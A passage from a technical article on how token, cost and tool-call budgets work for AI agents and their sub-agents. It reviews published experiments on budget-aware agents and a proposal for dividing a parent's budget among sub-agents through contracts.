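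The parent can't resume Claude Code's built-in agents for exploring code and planning, which run only once.

### Whether sub-agents' work counts

The limits above differ in whether they include delegated work, and for two of them the documentation leaves the question open.

| Limit | What it counts | Do sub-agents count towards it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research prompts | Sub-agents, and tool calls per sub-agent | The lead agent has guidelines for the number of sub-agents; each sub-agent has its own call cap |
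| Task budget | New tokens in one agent's task | Anthropic does not say |
| max_tokens | Tokens generated in one response | No, it applies to each request separately |
| Managed Agents cap | Token cost of the session | Yes, including all sub-agents in the session |
| maxTurns | Turns of one sub-agent | Anthropic does not say whether turns of its own sub-agents count |

A task budget's countdown covers what one model generates and reads, which suggests that it excludes most of the tokens a sub-agent uses. Suppose a developer's program offers delegation as a tool, and a sub-agent uses 200,000 tokens before returning a 1,500-token report. The parent reads only the report, so its countdown would probably fall by about 1,500 tokens plus those it used to write the task. The parent could delegate work that uses a very large number of tokens and still appear to be well within its budget.

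If maxTurns covers only a sub-agent's own turns, it has a similar gap, which developers can close with the Agent SDK's shared spending limit.

### A 64,000-token task under both limits

The following example uses invented prices and token counts. An agent has to review a codebase. In each round it generates 3,000 tokens of thinking and a tool call, then reads a result of 5,000 tokens, so a round uses 8,000 tokens of a task budget. A full report takes 5,000 tokens. Input costs $2 per million tokens and output $10, without caching. The example ignores the short opening prompt.

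With a task budget of 64,000 tokens, the countdown stands at 8,000 after seven rounds. A model that paces itself well now stops reading files and writes its report. It finishes with 3,000 tokens left, having used 61,000. Its seven tool requests and the report required 224,000 input tokens and 26,000 output tokens, so the run costs

0.224 × $2 + 0.026 × $10 ≈ $0.71.

The task budget does not stop the model if it ignores the countdown. After 20 tool requests, the run would have cost $3.64 and the model might still not have written a report.

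Now suppose the agent runs in Managed Agents with a spending cap of $0.71, exactly the cost of the successful run, and no countdown. After seven tool requests it has spent about $0.55. It gets no signal to finish, so it makes an eighth request for another file, which brings the cost to $0.69. That is still below the cap, so the platform allows a ninth. The cost reaches $0.85, the session pauses with budget_reached, and the caller has no report.

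The agent has used 67,000 tokens as the task budget counts them, only 6,000 more than in the successful run. If the caller raises the cap to $1.10 and the model writes its report next, the whole task will cost about $1.04.

A developer would ideally use both limits, the countdown to prompt the report and a somewhat higher cap to stop a model that continues past it. But Anthropic doesn't support task budgets, which provide the countdown, in Managed Agents or Claude Code. In Managed Agents, the developer can write a token target into the prompt and set the cap higher, perhaps at $1 in this example, but the model has to estimate its own token use. Direct API requests can include the countdown, but the developer has to write the program that stops the loop.

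## Experiments with agents that are told their budget

Anthropic gives no figures for how often models exceed a task budget, but four published experiments measure how agents behave when they have one. The experiments differ in whether anything stopped the agent at the limit. If software ends every run at 100 calls, the results can show how well an agent uses 100 calls, but not whether it would have stopped on its own.

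### A running count of tool calls

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The agents had one tool for searching and another for reading a page. In the main comparison, each tool had a budget of 100 calls. Software ended any agent's run when either budget ran out, but only some agents could see how many calls they had left.

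Agents that were not told their budget gained little from a larger one. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, the search test that Anthropic also used.

| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Searches made | Pages read | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
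| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| With a running count | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the allowance from 30 calls to 100 added less than half a search per question. The agents usually ended the run themselves because they had an answer that seemed good enough or were stuck. Their context didn't show that more than 80 searches were still available. Liu and colleagues found that only 0.8% of the BrowseComp questions needed more than 50 calls, so a cap of 50 would have stopped very few of these runs.

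The proposed remedy, Budget Tracker, consists only of text that software adds to the conversation, so the model needs no extra training. At the start, the agent gets brief advice on how to use its tools at different budget levels. After every tool result, it sees how many calls to each tool it has used and how many remain, with an instruction to make the best use of them.

With 100 calls per tool, the tracker improved accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three tests. The gains were small, between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 12.2% to 14.0% on BrowseComp. Some gains are no larger than the variation between the three runs behind each average, but the improvement in all nine combinations is some evidence that the effect is real.

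Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the tracker matched the standard agent's accuracy with 40.4% fewer searches and at 31.3% lower cost. In that comparison, the agent with the tracker was allowed 10 calls and the standard agent 100. When both were allowed 10, the agent with the tracker cost 31% more and answered more questions correctly. The tracker made the agent use more of its allowance, which helps on hard questions but is not a saving. The agents with the tracker got both the count and the advice, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

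A more elaborate version, called BATS, adds planning and checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. Depending on the result and the calls left, the agent then accepts the answer, investigates further or tries another approach. When the budget runs out, a model picks the best of the checked answers, so an answer found early is not lost.

### Instructions, blocked calls and a planner

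No agent could overspend in the tracker experiment, but some could in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a test in which agents call online services such as financial databases. Each task had a budget of 50 credits and about 20 tools to choose from, with random prices between 5 and 50 credits per call. The average price was therefore 27.5 credits, so an agent that ignored prices could afford fewer than two calls.

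One group of agents received no cost information. A second group saw the prices, the budget and, after each call, its spending so far, but nothing prevented it from overspending. For the other four agents, software blocked any call that the budget could not cover. Three of them used existing methods: a tree search that drops branches over the budget, a planner that allots calls to tools in advance, and BATS. The fourth used INTENT, the researchers' own planner. A task counted as solved only if the agent answered correctly and stayed within budget.

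| Agent | Calls blocked at the limit? | GPT-4.1 mini: overspent | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: overspent | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | No | 65.5% | 19.1% | 75.3% | 18.1% |
| Instruction and running cost | No | 32.8% | 30.9% | 12.4% | 48.5% |
| Tree search | Yes | 0% | 44.9% | 0% | 57.2% |
| Calls allotted in advance | Yes | 0% | 46.4% | 0% | 57.7% |
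| BATS | Yes | 0% | 53.0% | 0% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | Yes | 0% | 63.8% | 0% | 76.0% |

The instruction halved the share of tasks on which GPT-4.1 mini overspent, and GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, improved even more. But GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on almost a third of the tasks. Its average cost was 43.4 credits, comfortably below 50, so the average alone would not have revealed the overspending.

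With GPT-4.1 mini, even the blocked agents without INTENT solved 14 to 22 percentage points more tasks than the instructed agent. With GPT-5 nano, they solved 4 to 9 points more. Blocking alone doesn't explain the difference, because these agents also searched or planned differently. The experiment didn't include an agent that received the same instruction and differed only in having calls refused when they would exceed the budget.

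A rough calculation suggests how well such an agent might have done. GPT-4.1 mini solved 46% of the tasks on which it followed the instruction and stayed within budget (30.9 divided by 67.2). If it had done equally well on the tasks where it overspent, it would have solved 46% overall, about as many as the first two blocked methods. The same calculation for GPT-5 nano gives 55%, also close to those methods. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the tasks on which agents overspent may be harder. Still, they suggest that much of the gain came from preventing runs from failing for overspending.

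### How the INTENT planner decides

INTENT checks each tool call before the agent can make it:

1. The agent proposes a call, and the planner holds it back.
2. A small language model invents a plausible successful result for the call. The agent continues from this result, and the small model supplies further invented results until the agent would give its answer. This reveals which calls the agent plans to make.
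3. A second small model estimates the probability that each planned call would give the agent what it wants.
4. The planner divides each call's price by that probability. If a call succeeds half the time and the agent retries until it works, the agent needs two attempts on average and pays twice the price.
5. The planner adds up these costs and compares the total with the remaining budget.
6. If the plan looks too expensive, the planner rejects the call and shows the agent the planned calls with their prices and probabilities, so that it can choose again.

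For planned calls with prices *p*ₖ and success probabilities *ρ*ₖ, and a remaining budget *B*, the planner allows the next call if the call itself is affordable and

*γ* · Σ *p*ₖ/*ρ*ₖ ≤ *B*.

The factor *γ* sets how cautious the planner is. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.5, so the planner counted only half of its deliberately pessimistic estimate.

One example is a request for Google's cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The instructed agent began with a cash-flow tool that cost 38 credits, leaving 12 of its 50. It then wrote that it would use the remaining 12 to fetch the balance sheet, which cost 23. This brought its total to 61 credits, and the agent noted in its answer that it had exceeded the budget by 11. It had been given both the price and the remaining budget but failed to compare them.

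With INTENT, the agent proposed the same first call. The planner estimated a 35% chance of success and a cost of about 109 credits, including expected retries. The next planned call added about 11. Half of the total is 60 credits, so the planner rejected the first call. It also rejected a 7-credit alternative with only a 2% chance of success. The agent then found a 9-credit tool and bought the other two statements, spending 43 credits in all.

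The forecasts can be wrong. In the run without INTENT, for example, the 38-credit tool worked on the first attempt. To limit the damage from such errors, the planner allows a rejected call if the agent immediately proposes it again and the remaining budget covers it. The forecast is therefore closer to an advisory limit, and the enforced limit is the remaining budget.

With GPT-4.1 mini, the full planner solved 63.8% of the tasks, and a simplified version that forecast only the next call, without simulating the rest of the plan, solved 60.2%. Developers could probably get most of the benefit from a good estimate of whether the next call will work.

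The budget covers only tool prices, not INTENT's own computation. With either model, the planner and agent together used about three times as many tokens as the instructed agent. The extra tokens are worthwhile when the tools are expensive, but they would not be for a sub-agent whose main cost is tokens.

### Predicting the budget still needed

An agent can correctly calculate its remaining budget and still start work that needs more than that. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict how much more they will need. The agents first worked through a task without a budget constraint while software logged every step. The researchers then replayed each run, stopping at every turn except the last to tell the same model how much it had used. At each stop, the model had to give a lower and upper bound on the budget still needed, or declare the task impossible. Runs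 that went past a fixed limit counted as failures.

The test therefore measures prediction and not compliance. For runs that succeeded, an interval scores zero if it misses the true amount. Otherwise its score is

1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / true amount,

with a minimum of zero. If an agent needs another 1,000 tokens, an estimate of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. An estimate of 600 to 900 scores nothing, and neither does 0 to 2,000, which is correct but useless.

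Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), questions that require several searches, software repairs from the SWE-bench test, and managing a simulated warehouse. Each model did 64 runs for the software repairs and 128 for each of the other tasks.

Models that performed well on a task did not necessarily make good predictions. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but only 23.1% of its intervals contained the true amount. Sonnet 4.6 solved slightly fewer tasks, but 36.5% of its intervals contained the true amount. On Sokoban, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at recognising runs that would fail, but fewer than 9% of its intervals were correct.

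Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness. This figure calls for some caution because they give the same value for three different pairs of measures. They also refer to 20 combinations of model and task, but the warehouse task has no success rate, which leaves 15. Across those 15, the published results give a correlation of about 0.44 between task success and the share of correct intervals. Without Qwen3-235B, the least successful model on all three tasks, the correlation drops to about zero, so among the four stronger models, task success is almost unrelated to how well a model predicts its resource use.

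In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still considered the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A parent that relies on a sub-agent to warn it of trouble may therefore get the warning when little budget is left to save.

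Late warnings still have some value. Automatically stopping each run at the model's first report that it was impossible would have saved between 28% (Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The search runs were so short that stopping them early would have saved almost nothing.

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these predictions on Sokoban. Its accuracy in judging whether a task was feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on worked examples. The share of its intervals that contained the true amount rose from 10.5% to 47% after further training by reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, the model declared every task impossible or produced answers in an invalid format.

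The model that scored 47% reached 56.7% on the search questions and 78.5% on warehouse costs, so 47% is not a general ceiling, although the summary of *BAGEN* gives that impression. Very wide intervals can also raise the figure easily, but they are less useful. Perhaps more important for developers, trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when they moved to a different task.

### Rewards that make overspending costly

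Agents may also overspend because nothing in their training discouraged it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested this with two Qwen3.5 models of 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests used AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The budget limited steps, app calls or generated tokens, and the researchers trained a separate version of the model for each type of budget. Other tests limited turns in BabyAI, a simple grid world.

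Every agent saw its total budget at the start and the remaining amount after each turn, along with advice on how to use less of it. With a step budget, for example, the advice was to put several calls in one block of code. The original models still often failed to finish tasks within budget. Even with 36 steps, the largest step budget in the test, the 9B model finished 37% of the tasks within budget and the 4B model 19%. With token budgets, the 9B model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of its runs.

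Training that rewards only success can't teach a model to adapt to its budget. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 steps and solves the task once in 8 steps and once in 15. Both runs earn a reward of 1, so training reinforces them equally. If longer runs succeed more often, training may even favour them. Lamb and colleagues trained a model this way, and it used similar amounts of resources whatever the stated budget, although it had the same budget information as the other models.

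They compared this model with ten methods that account for the budget. In the formulas below, *R* is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 otherwise, and *c* is spending divided by the budget. *V* is 1 if the agent overspends and 0 otherwise, *x* is the excess max(*c* − 1, 0), and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). The example values are for a budget of 10 steps. The last column shows the average gap between each method and the best method at each budget, measured by the share of tasks solved within budget.

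| Method | Reward | Solved in 8 steps | Solved in 15 steps | Failed after 15 steps | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | *R* − ½ min(*x*, 1) − Λ*V* | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | *R*(1 − *V*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | *R* − min(1, *c*/2) | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | *R* + 1 − 2σ(2*x*) | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | *R* − σ(2(*c* − 1)) | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
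| Exp-Mag | *R* · exp(−2*x*) | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | *R*(1 − *V*) − *V* | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | *R* − Λ*V* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | *R* when the run stops at the budget | 1 | 0 (stopped at 10) | 0 (stopped at 10) | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | *R* − ½ min(*x*, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

In Dual and Rate, Λ changes during training. It rises when the agent overspends in more than 5% of runs at a given budget and falls when the share is lower. The table uses the maximum Λ, which is 0.5 for Dual and 1 for Rate.

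Linear-Mag did worst, probably because a solved task always receives a reward of at least 0.5, however far the agent exceeds its budget. Gate, one of the simplest possible rewards, came second. It did much better than Trunc, which ends a training run at the budget, so an early cut-off is not the best method for training. With Gate, a run that exceeds the budget continues but receives no reward, so training can discourage the actions the agent took after passing the limit. Trunc can't discourage those actions because its runs never go past the budget.

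Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally had the best compliance, but they solved fewer tasks within budget than those trained with Gate. Gate-Neg scores an overspent success at −1 and a failure within budget at 0, so an agent scores higher by giving up within budget than by finishing slightly over it. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this makes agents hesitant near the limit. Developers who want a sub-agent to stop early and report may prefer this, while those who mainly want finished tasks may not. The makers of Kimi K3, an open model from China, have already used a penalty of this kind in its training.

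Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a 10-step budget compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a 32-step budget. The agent trained only on success made about one call per step at every budget, although it received the same advice about combining calls.

This behaviour carried over to unfamiliar budgets. The 9B model trained with six step budgets between 10 and 29, and its improvements persisted in tests with budgets from 4 to 36. The token-budget tests used new values only within the training range. The better methods also kept their lead on harder AppWorld tasks with new apps, and on 3,116 scenarios from ASTRA, a different test of personal assistants. Agents controlled ASTRA through the same kind of Python interface, so it is a fairly easy test of transfer.

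Even with training, no method kept every agent within every budget, and most comparisons rest on one training run per method. Lamb and colleagues conclude that "a strict deployment budget therefore still requires a cutoff".

### Tight budgets and deadlines

Researchers use the term "token elasticity" for overspending when a stated budget is tight. Compliance figures alone can't show that the tight budget causes the overspending, because an agent that always uses 20 steps will exceed a budget of 10 and stay within a budget of 30 without reacting to either. Showing this requires comparing how much the agent uses at each budget.

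In the experiments by Lamb and colleagues, the agent trained only on success behaved almost like this indifferent agent. Agents trained with budget penalties generally used fewer steps and tokens when the budget was smaller, as a developer would want. Their use of app calls depended much more on the difficulty of the task than on the budget. If a task needs 15 calls and the budget is 10, the agent has to exceed the budget, fail or return part of the work.

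None of these four experiments tests deadlines, which are a separate problem. The closest is the warehouse simulation in *BAGEN*, which has a limit in weeks. But these are simulated weeks that pass as the agent takes its turns, so predicting them is much like predicting a number of steps. Lamb and colleagues leave delays to future work.

The results for steps and tokens probably don't carry over to time limits. An agent can count its steps, because each turn uses exactly one, and it can at least roughly estimate its token use from the length of its output. But a tool result looks the same whether it took two seconds or ten minutes. Unless the software adds the time to the conversation, an agent told to finish within ten minutes can only guess how much time has passed.

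An agent that can run code can check the clock itself. The AppWorld instructions tell agents to do this when a task depends on the date or time, because otherwise they might guess. But checking takes a call, and the agent has to remember to check. It would be more reliable for the software to add the remaining time to every tool result, as Budget Tracker does with remaining calls. An agent stuck inside a tool call would still see no update, as with Hermes's warning, so software would also have to enforce the deadline.

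### What a stated limit is good for

These results support telling agents their limits. An agent that can see its budget may search more thoroughly when it has calls to spare, choose cheaper tools or combine several calls in one step. It can also reserve part of the budget for finishing. In AppWorld, the agent must make a final call to mark the task complete, and this call counts towards the budget, so an agent that uses its whole budget on the work fails even if the work is done. INTENT's budget covers only tools, so an agent blocked from making more tool calls can still write an answer.

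None of these results guarantees that an agent will stay within its budget. An overspending rate of 12.4% may be acceptable for cheap tasks, but not for a job that runs thousands of times overnight. Models newer and larger than GPT-5 nano may well do better, but the models in *BAGEN*, which included several strong ones, all tended to underestimate the cost of their work. An agent with this bias can exceed its budget even when it is trying to stay within it, whereas an enforced limit doesn't depend on the agent's forecast.

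All four experiments used single agents that did not delegate, and there are reasons to expect more trouble when they do. Suppose that a parent starts five sub-agents, each with its own stated budget, and that each stays within it as often as the instructed GPT-5 nano did, 87.6% of the time. If their behaviour is independent, the chance that all five comply is

0.876⁵ ≈ 0.52.

At GPT-4.1 mini's rate of 67.2%, it would be only 14%. Sub-agents working on related problems may also hit the same obstacle, in which case they would overrun together.

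If sub-agents shared one budget, savings by one could make up for overuse by another. But the remaining amount could then fall while a sub-agent was idle, because the others were using it. Lamb and colleagues trained their agents with a fixed total and a balance that changed only through the agent's own actions. It is unknown whether such an agent would adapt to use by others. A parent would also have to predict how much of the budget will go to work that it doesn't do itself and mostly can't see, which is likely to be harder than the predictions that agents in *BAGEN* already got wrong.

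## Agent Contracts: dividing a parent's budget among sub-agents

If the parent gives each sub-agent a fixed share of the budget, other agents can't reduce that share. In *Agent Contracts* (January 2026), the independent researchers Ye and Tan propose rules for dividing a budget this way. They open with the unverified story of the $47,000 loop and call runaway spending the "$47K problem", but their rules don't depend on whether the story is true.

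### From assigning a task to limiting its cost

The idea of a contract between programs is much older. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how a network of computers could share work without a central controller. A computer with a task to assign becomes its manager and announces it to the others. Suitable computers send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it rates highest. This contractor can split the task and award the pieces to others, which makes it a manager too.

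In Smith's example, a network maps vehicle traffic. A computer without sensors announces that it needs signal data, and sensor stations in the area reply with bids that list their positions and equipment. The announcement's deadline applies only to the bids. The contract has entries for the manager, the task, the results and any subcontracts, but none for how much computing the task may use.

In Smith's design, when a manager terminates a contract, the contractor must also end its subcontracts, which would otherwise keep running as orphans. A contractor can also send an interim report on a partly completed task. Ye and Tan keep the contract but change its main question from who should do a task to how many resources the task may use.

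### The seven parts of a contract

Ye and Tan define a contract as

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ).

The table applies the definition to an invented task, in which a parent preparing a buyer's guide asks a sub-agent how long home batteries last. The amounts in the resources row are sample values from Ye and Tan.

| Part | What it sets | In the battery task |
|---|---|---|
| *I*, input | What the sub-agent receives | The question and two articles the parent has already found |
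| *O*, output | The form and minimum quality of the result | A table of lifetimes, at least 80% of them correct |
| *S*, skills | The tools and abilities it may use | Web search and a page reader, but no payment tool |
| *R*, resources | The most it may use of each resource | 100,000 tokens, 10 searches and $5 |
| *T*, time | A starting time and a duration | 10 minutes from 14:00 |
| Φ, success criteria | Weighted conditions and a threshold | Figures for five brands (0.5), a source for each figure (0.3), an explanation of conflicting figures (0.2); threshold 0.8 |
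| Ψ, termination conditions | Events that end the contract, whether or not it has succeeded | An exhausted resource, the end of the ten minutes, a cancellation or a critical error |

The input and the resources are separate because the length of a task's description is a poor predictor of the resources it needs. The battery question is one sentence long, but answering it could take dozens of pages of reading.

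A sub-agent succeeds when the weights of the conditions it has met add up to the threshold:

Σ *w*ᵢ · **1**[*φ*ᵢ] ≥ *θ*,

where **1**[*φ*ᵢ] is 1 if the sub-agent has met condition *φ*ᵢ and 0 otherwise. With figures for five brands and a source for each, the sub-agent reaches 0.8 and can finish without explaining the conflicts. Weights therefore let a developer decide in advance what a sub-agent may leave out.

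A contract's limits are much easier to enforce than its quality terms. Software can count tokens and searches, track time and withhold the payment tool. But it can't check whether 80% of the lifetimes are correct unless it already has the right answers or has another model judge them, which also uses tokens and can go wrong. For open-ended research, the quality terms will often work more like instructions than limits.

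Ye and Tan measure how close a sub-agent is to its limits by the largest share it has used of any resource or of its time. Suppose the battery agent has used 4 of its 10 minutes, 55,000 of its 100,000 tokens and 9 of its 10 searches. Those shares are 40%, 55% and 90%, so its utilisation is 90%, and a warning set at 80% would already have appeared. The largest share is more useful than the average, which would be 62% and wouldn't show that only one search is left.

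### How a contract ends

A contract begins as drafted and becomes active when its resources are available. At that point the software sets them aside and starts monitoring. An active contract ends in one of four states:

- Fulfilled: the sub-agent has met enough of the success criteria within its limits.
- Violated: it has used up a resource first.
- Expired: its time has run out.
- Terminated: someone has cancelled the contract.

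Ye and Tan's definitions conflict when a sub-agent's use equals its budget. The first allows the sub-agent to use its full budget, but the second counts the contract as violated once it has done so. Under the second definition, the battery agent would break its contract by making its tenth permitted search, unless it had already met the success criteria. A developer who follows the proposal should treat only use above the limit as a violation, and refuse an eleventh search.

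The final state also doesn't record how much work the sub-agent did. A sub-agent that runs out of tokens with figures for four brands ends in the same state as one with no figures. Smith's interim reports would distinguish the two, but the new contract has no equivalent.

### The conservation rule

Ye and Tan compared eight kits for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All had limits on iterations and time, and seven fully supported token limits, but none had a rule for dividing a budget among agents. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's Agent SDK, whose shared spending limit caps the total but doesn't set how much each sub-agent may spend.

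The conservation rule covers the total. For every resource *r*, the use by all agents together must not exceed the parent's budget:

Σⱼ *c*ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ ≤ *B*⁽ʳ⁾,

where *c*ⱼ is the amount that agent *j* uses and *B* is the budget. The rule applies to each resource separately, so unused tokens can't pay for extra searches.

To keep to the rule, the parent divides the budget before the work starts. It first holds back a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, for coordination and unexpected costs. It can then divide the rest in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each sub-agent's task:

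*b*ⱼ = (*ω*ⱼ / Σ *ω*ₖ) · (*B* − *B*_reserve),

where *b*ⱼ is the share of agent *j* and *ω*ⱼ its weight. Suppose a parent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10% and gives a researcher, an analyst and a writer weights of 3, 2 and 1. It divides 90,000 tokens, so the researcher gets 45,000, the analyst 30,000 and the writer 15,000.

The reserve belongs to the parent. If the researcher uses all 45,000 of its tokens for searching, it has none left to write up its findings, so it also needs a report reserve within its own share.

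If the parent can't judge how hard the tasks are, it can give each sub-agent 30,000 tokens. Alternatively, sub-agents can request an amount, and a coordinator can cap the requests so that nobody claims too much. Experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that sub-agents may more often request too little, because the models in the experiments usually underestimated how much they still needed.

When a sub-agent finishes, its unused tokens go into a shared pool together with the reserve:

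*B*_available = *B*_reserve + Σ (*b*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ), summed over the agents that have finished.

If the researcher finishes after using 25,000 tokens, it returns 20,000 and the pool becomes 30,000. The parent can give tokens from the pool to an analyst that is running short. The 25,000 tokens used, the 45,000 still assigned to the other two agents and the 30,000 in the pool still add up to 100,000.

The formula needs one correction in practice, because it adds returned tokens but doesn't subtract those the parent hands out again. If the parent gives the whole pool to the analyst, the formula still shows 30,000 until the analyst finishes. A program that relied on it could give the same 30,000 tokens to the writer, and the agents could then use 130,000 in total.

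The rule also controls fan-out when it is applied at every level, because the first agent's budget has to cover all 156 agents in the earlier example. But the shares shrink quickly. If each parent keeps 10% and divides the rest equally among five sub-agents, a budget of 100,000 tokens leaves 18,000 for each agent on the first level of delegation, 3,240 on the next and 583 on the lowest. An agent can hardly read a file and report on it with 583 tokens. Delegating this deeply keeps the total within budget but spends tokens on 125 agents that probably can't do anything useful.

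### Code review: 90% fewer tokens

Ye and Tan tested contracts in four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two of Google's smaller models. The experiment with the largest savings used 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or sent it back for revision.

The agents worked on every problem twice. With a contract, they were limited to 50,000 tokens, six model calls and three rounds of revision, and they saw how much they had used. Without one, they had no token limit and no information about resources, but they still had to stop after six rounds. The experiment therefore compared a tight limit with a looser one, and didn't test agents that could run without limit, as those in Khan's catalogue did.

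| Measure | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Standard deviation (calculated from the variance) | about 72,700 | about 3,200 |
| Mean rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Mean model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% (42) | 52.9% (37) |

Average use fell by 90% overall, by 92% on medium problems and by 76% on easy ones. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about twice the mean, which indicates that a few runs with very high use account for much of the average. A limit is meant to prevent such runs, but the reduction on a typical problem may have been well below 90%.

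The token limit can't have caused the saving. A single run that reached 50,000 tokens would have produced a variance of about 31 million among 70 runs, but the reported variance is 10.1 million, so no run with a contract came near the limit. The saving must have come from the instructions and running count, from the tighter limits on rounds and calls, or from both. Ye and Tan changed all of them at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Calls fell by half, but the average number of tokens per call also fell, from about 3,850 to 770. Fewer calls alone don't explain the result, although shorter conversations also reduce the tokens used per call. Testing the instructions and the limits separately would show which a developer needs.

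The agents solved five fewer problems with contracts. Ye and Tan point out that the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). If contracts had no effect on success, about 13% of such experiments would still show a difference at least this large. But by the usual approximation, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of 2, so it doesn't show that contracts had no effect. A developer should treat some loss of accuracy as likely until a larger experiment rules it out.

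Even if the loss is real, contracts may be worthwhile. The agents used about 57,700 tokens per solved problem without a contract and 6,500 with one. This is a very good trade for someone who can give the failed problems to a stronger model. It is less attractive if nobody checks the results, because the additional failures may then go unnoticed.

### Crisis messages and speed modes

A smaller experiment gave single agents 24 urgent scenarios in crisis communication. The contract set a quality threshold of 0.80 and a limit on iterations. It reduced token use by 23% (*p* = 0.005), and quality did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.32). A non-significant difference among 24 scenarios isn't evidence of equivalence, although Ye and Tan describe the quality as statistically equivalent.

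One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, whereas the agent with a contract completed the same scenario. This is only one case, but a plausible explanation is that an agent that doesn't know what counts as good enough can always find something else to improve. A quality threshold would give it a reason to stop before it reaches a resource limit.

In the experiment on speed modes, Ye and Tan ran 50 logic puzzles under three combinations of reasoning effort and timeout. There was no group without a contract. The table converts their percentages into numbers of puzzles and assumes that every timeout counted as a failure.

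| Mode | Reasoning effort | Timeout | Mean reasoning tokens | Solved | Timed out | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 0 | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 718 | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 1,519 | 43 | 5 | 2 |

Balanced mode solved 86% of the puzzles and urgent mode 70%, a gain that Ye and Tan present as the benefit of spending 75% more tokens. However, balanced mode also allowed three times as long. It had eight fewer failures and eight fewer timeouts than urgent mode, so the additional time could account for the whole improvement. Among puzzles that didn't time out, the success rates were almost the same, with urgent mode solving 35 of 37 and balanced mode 43 of 45. Testing whether the extra reasoning helped would require using the same timeout in every mode.

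Ye and Tan give an average time of 6.9 seconds for urgent mode, but 13 runs of 30 seconds would by themselves bring the average to 7.8. The average apparently leaves out the runs that timed out, so it understates how long a parent would wait.

Ye also maintains a software library for contracts, and its page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), *Agent Contracts*, describes the same modes differently. According to the page, urgent mode uses 20% more tokens than normal, and economical mode takes 50% longer. In the experiment, urgent mode used the fewest tokens and economical mode was faster than balanced. Developers should therefore choose the effort and the timeout themselves rather than rely on the mode names.

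### Zero violations and an overrun of 16,000 tokens

The experiment closest to ordinary delegation was a research pipeline in which a researcher, an analyst and a reporter worked one after another on 50 topics in technology, science, business, health and society. Under a contract, a parent divided a budget of up to 100,000 tokens among them, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The comparison runs had no limits. Several language models judged the reports.

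Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation rule in the 50 runs with contracts. They also report that one sub-agent received 40,000 tokens but used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

Both statements can be true because the experiment checked a different rule from the one in the definition. The definition limits what agents use, Σ *c*ⱼ ≤ *B*, whereas the experiment checked what the parent had allocated, Σ *b*ⱼ ≤ *B*. The shares still added up to no more than 100,000, however much of its own share the sub-agent used. Since the software enforces this check whenever the parent delegates, finding zero violations mainly confirms that the check works and does not measure spending.

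The run may also have satisfied the original rule. After the overrun, 44,000 tokens of the parent's budget remained, and the other two agents might have needed fewer than that. Ye and Tan don't give the total for that run.

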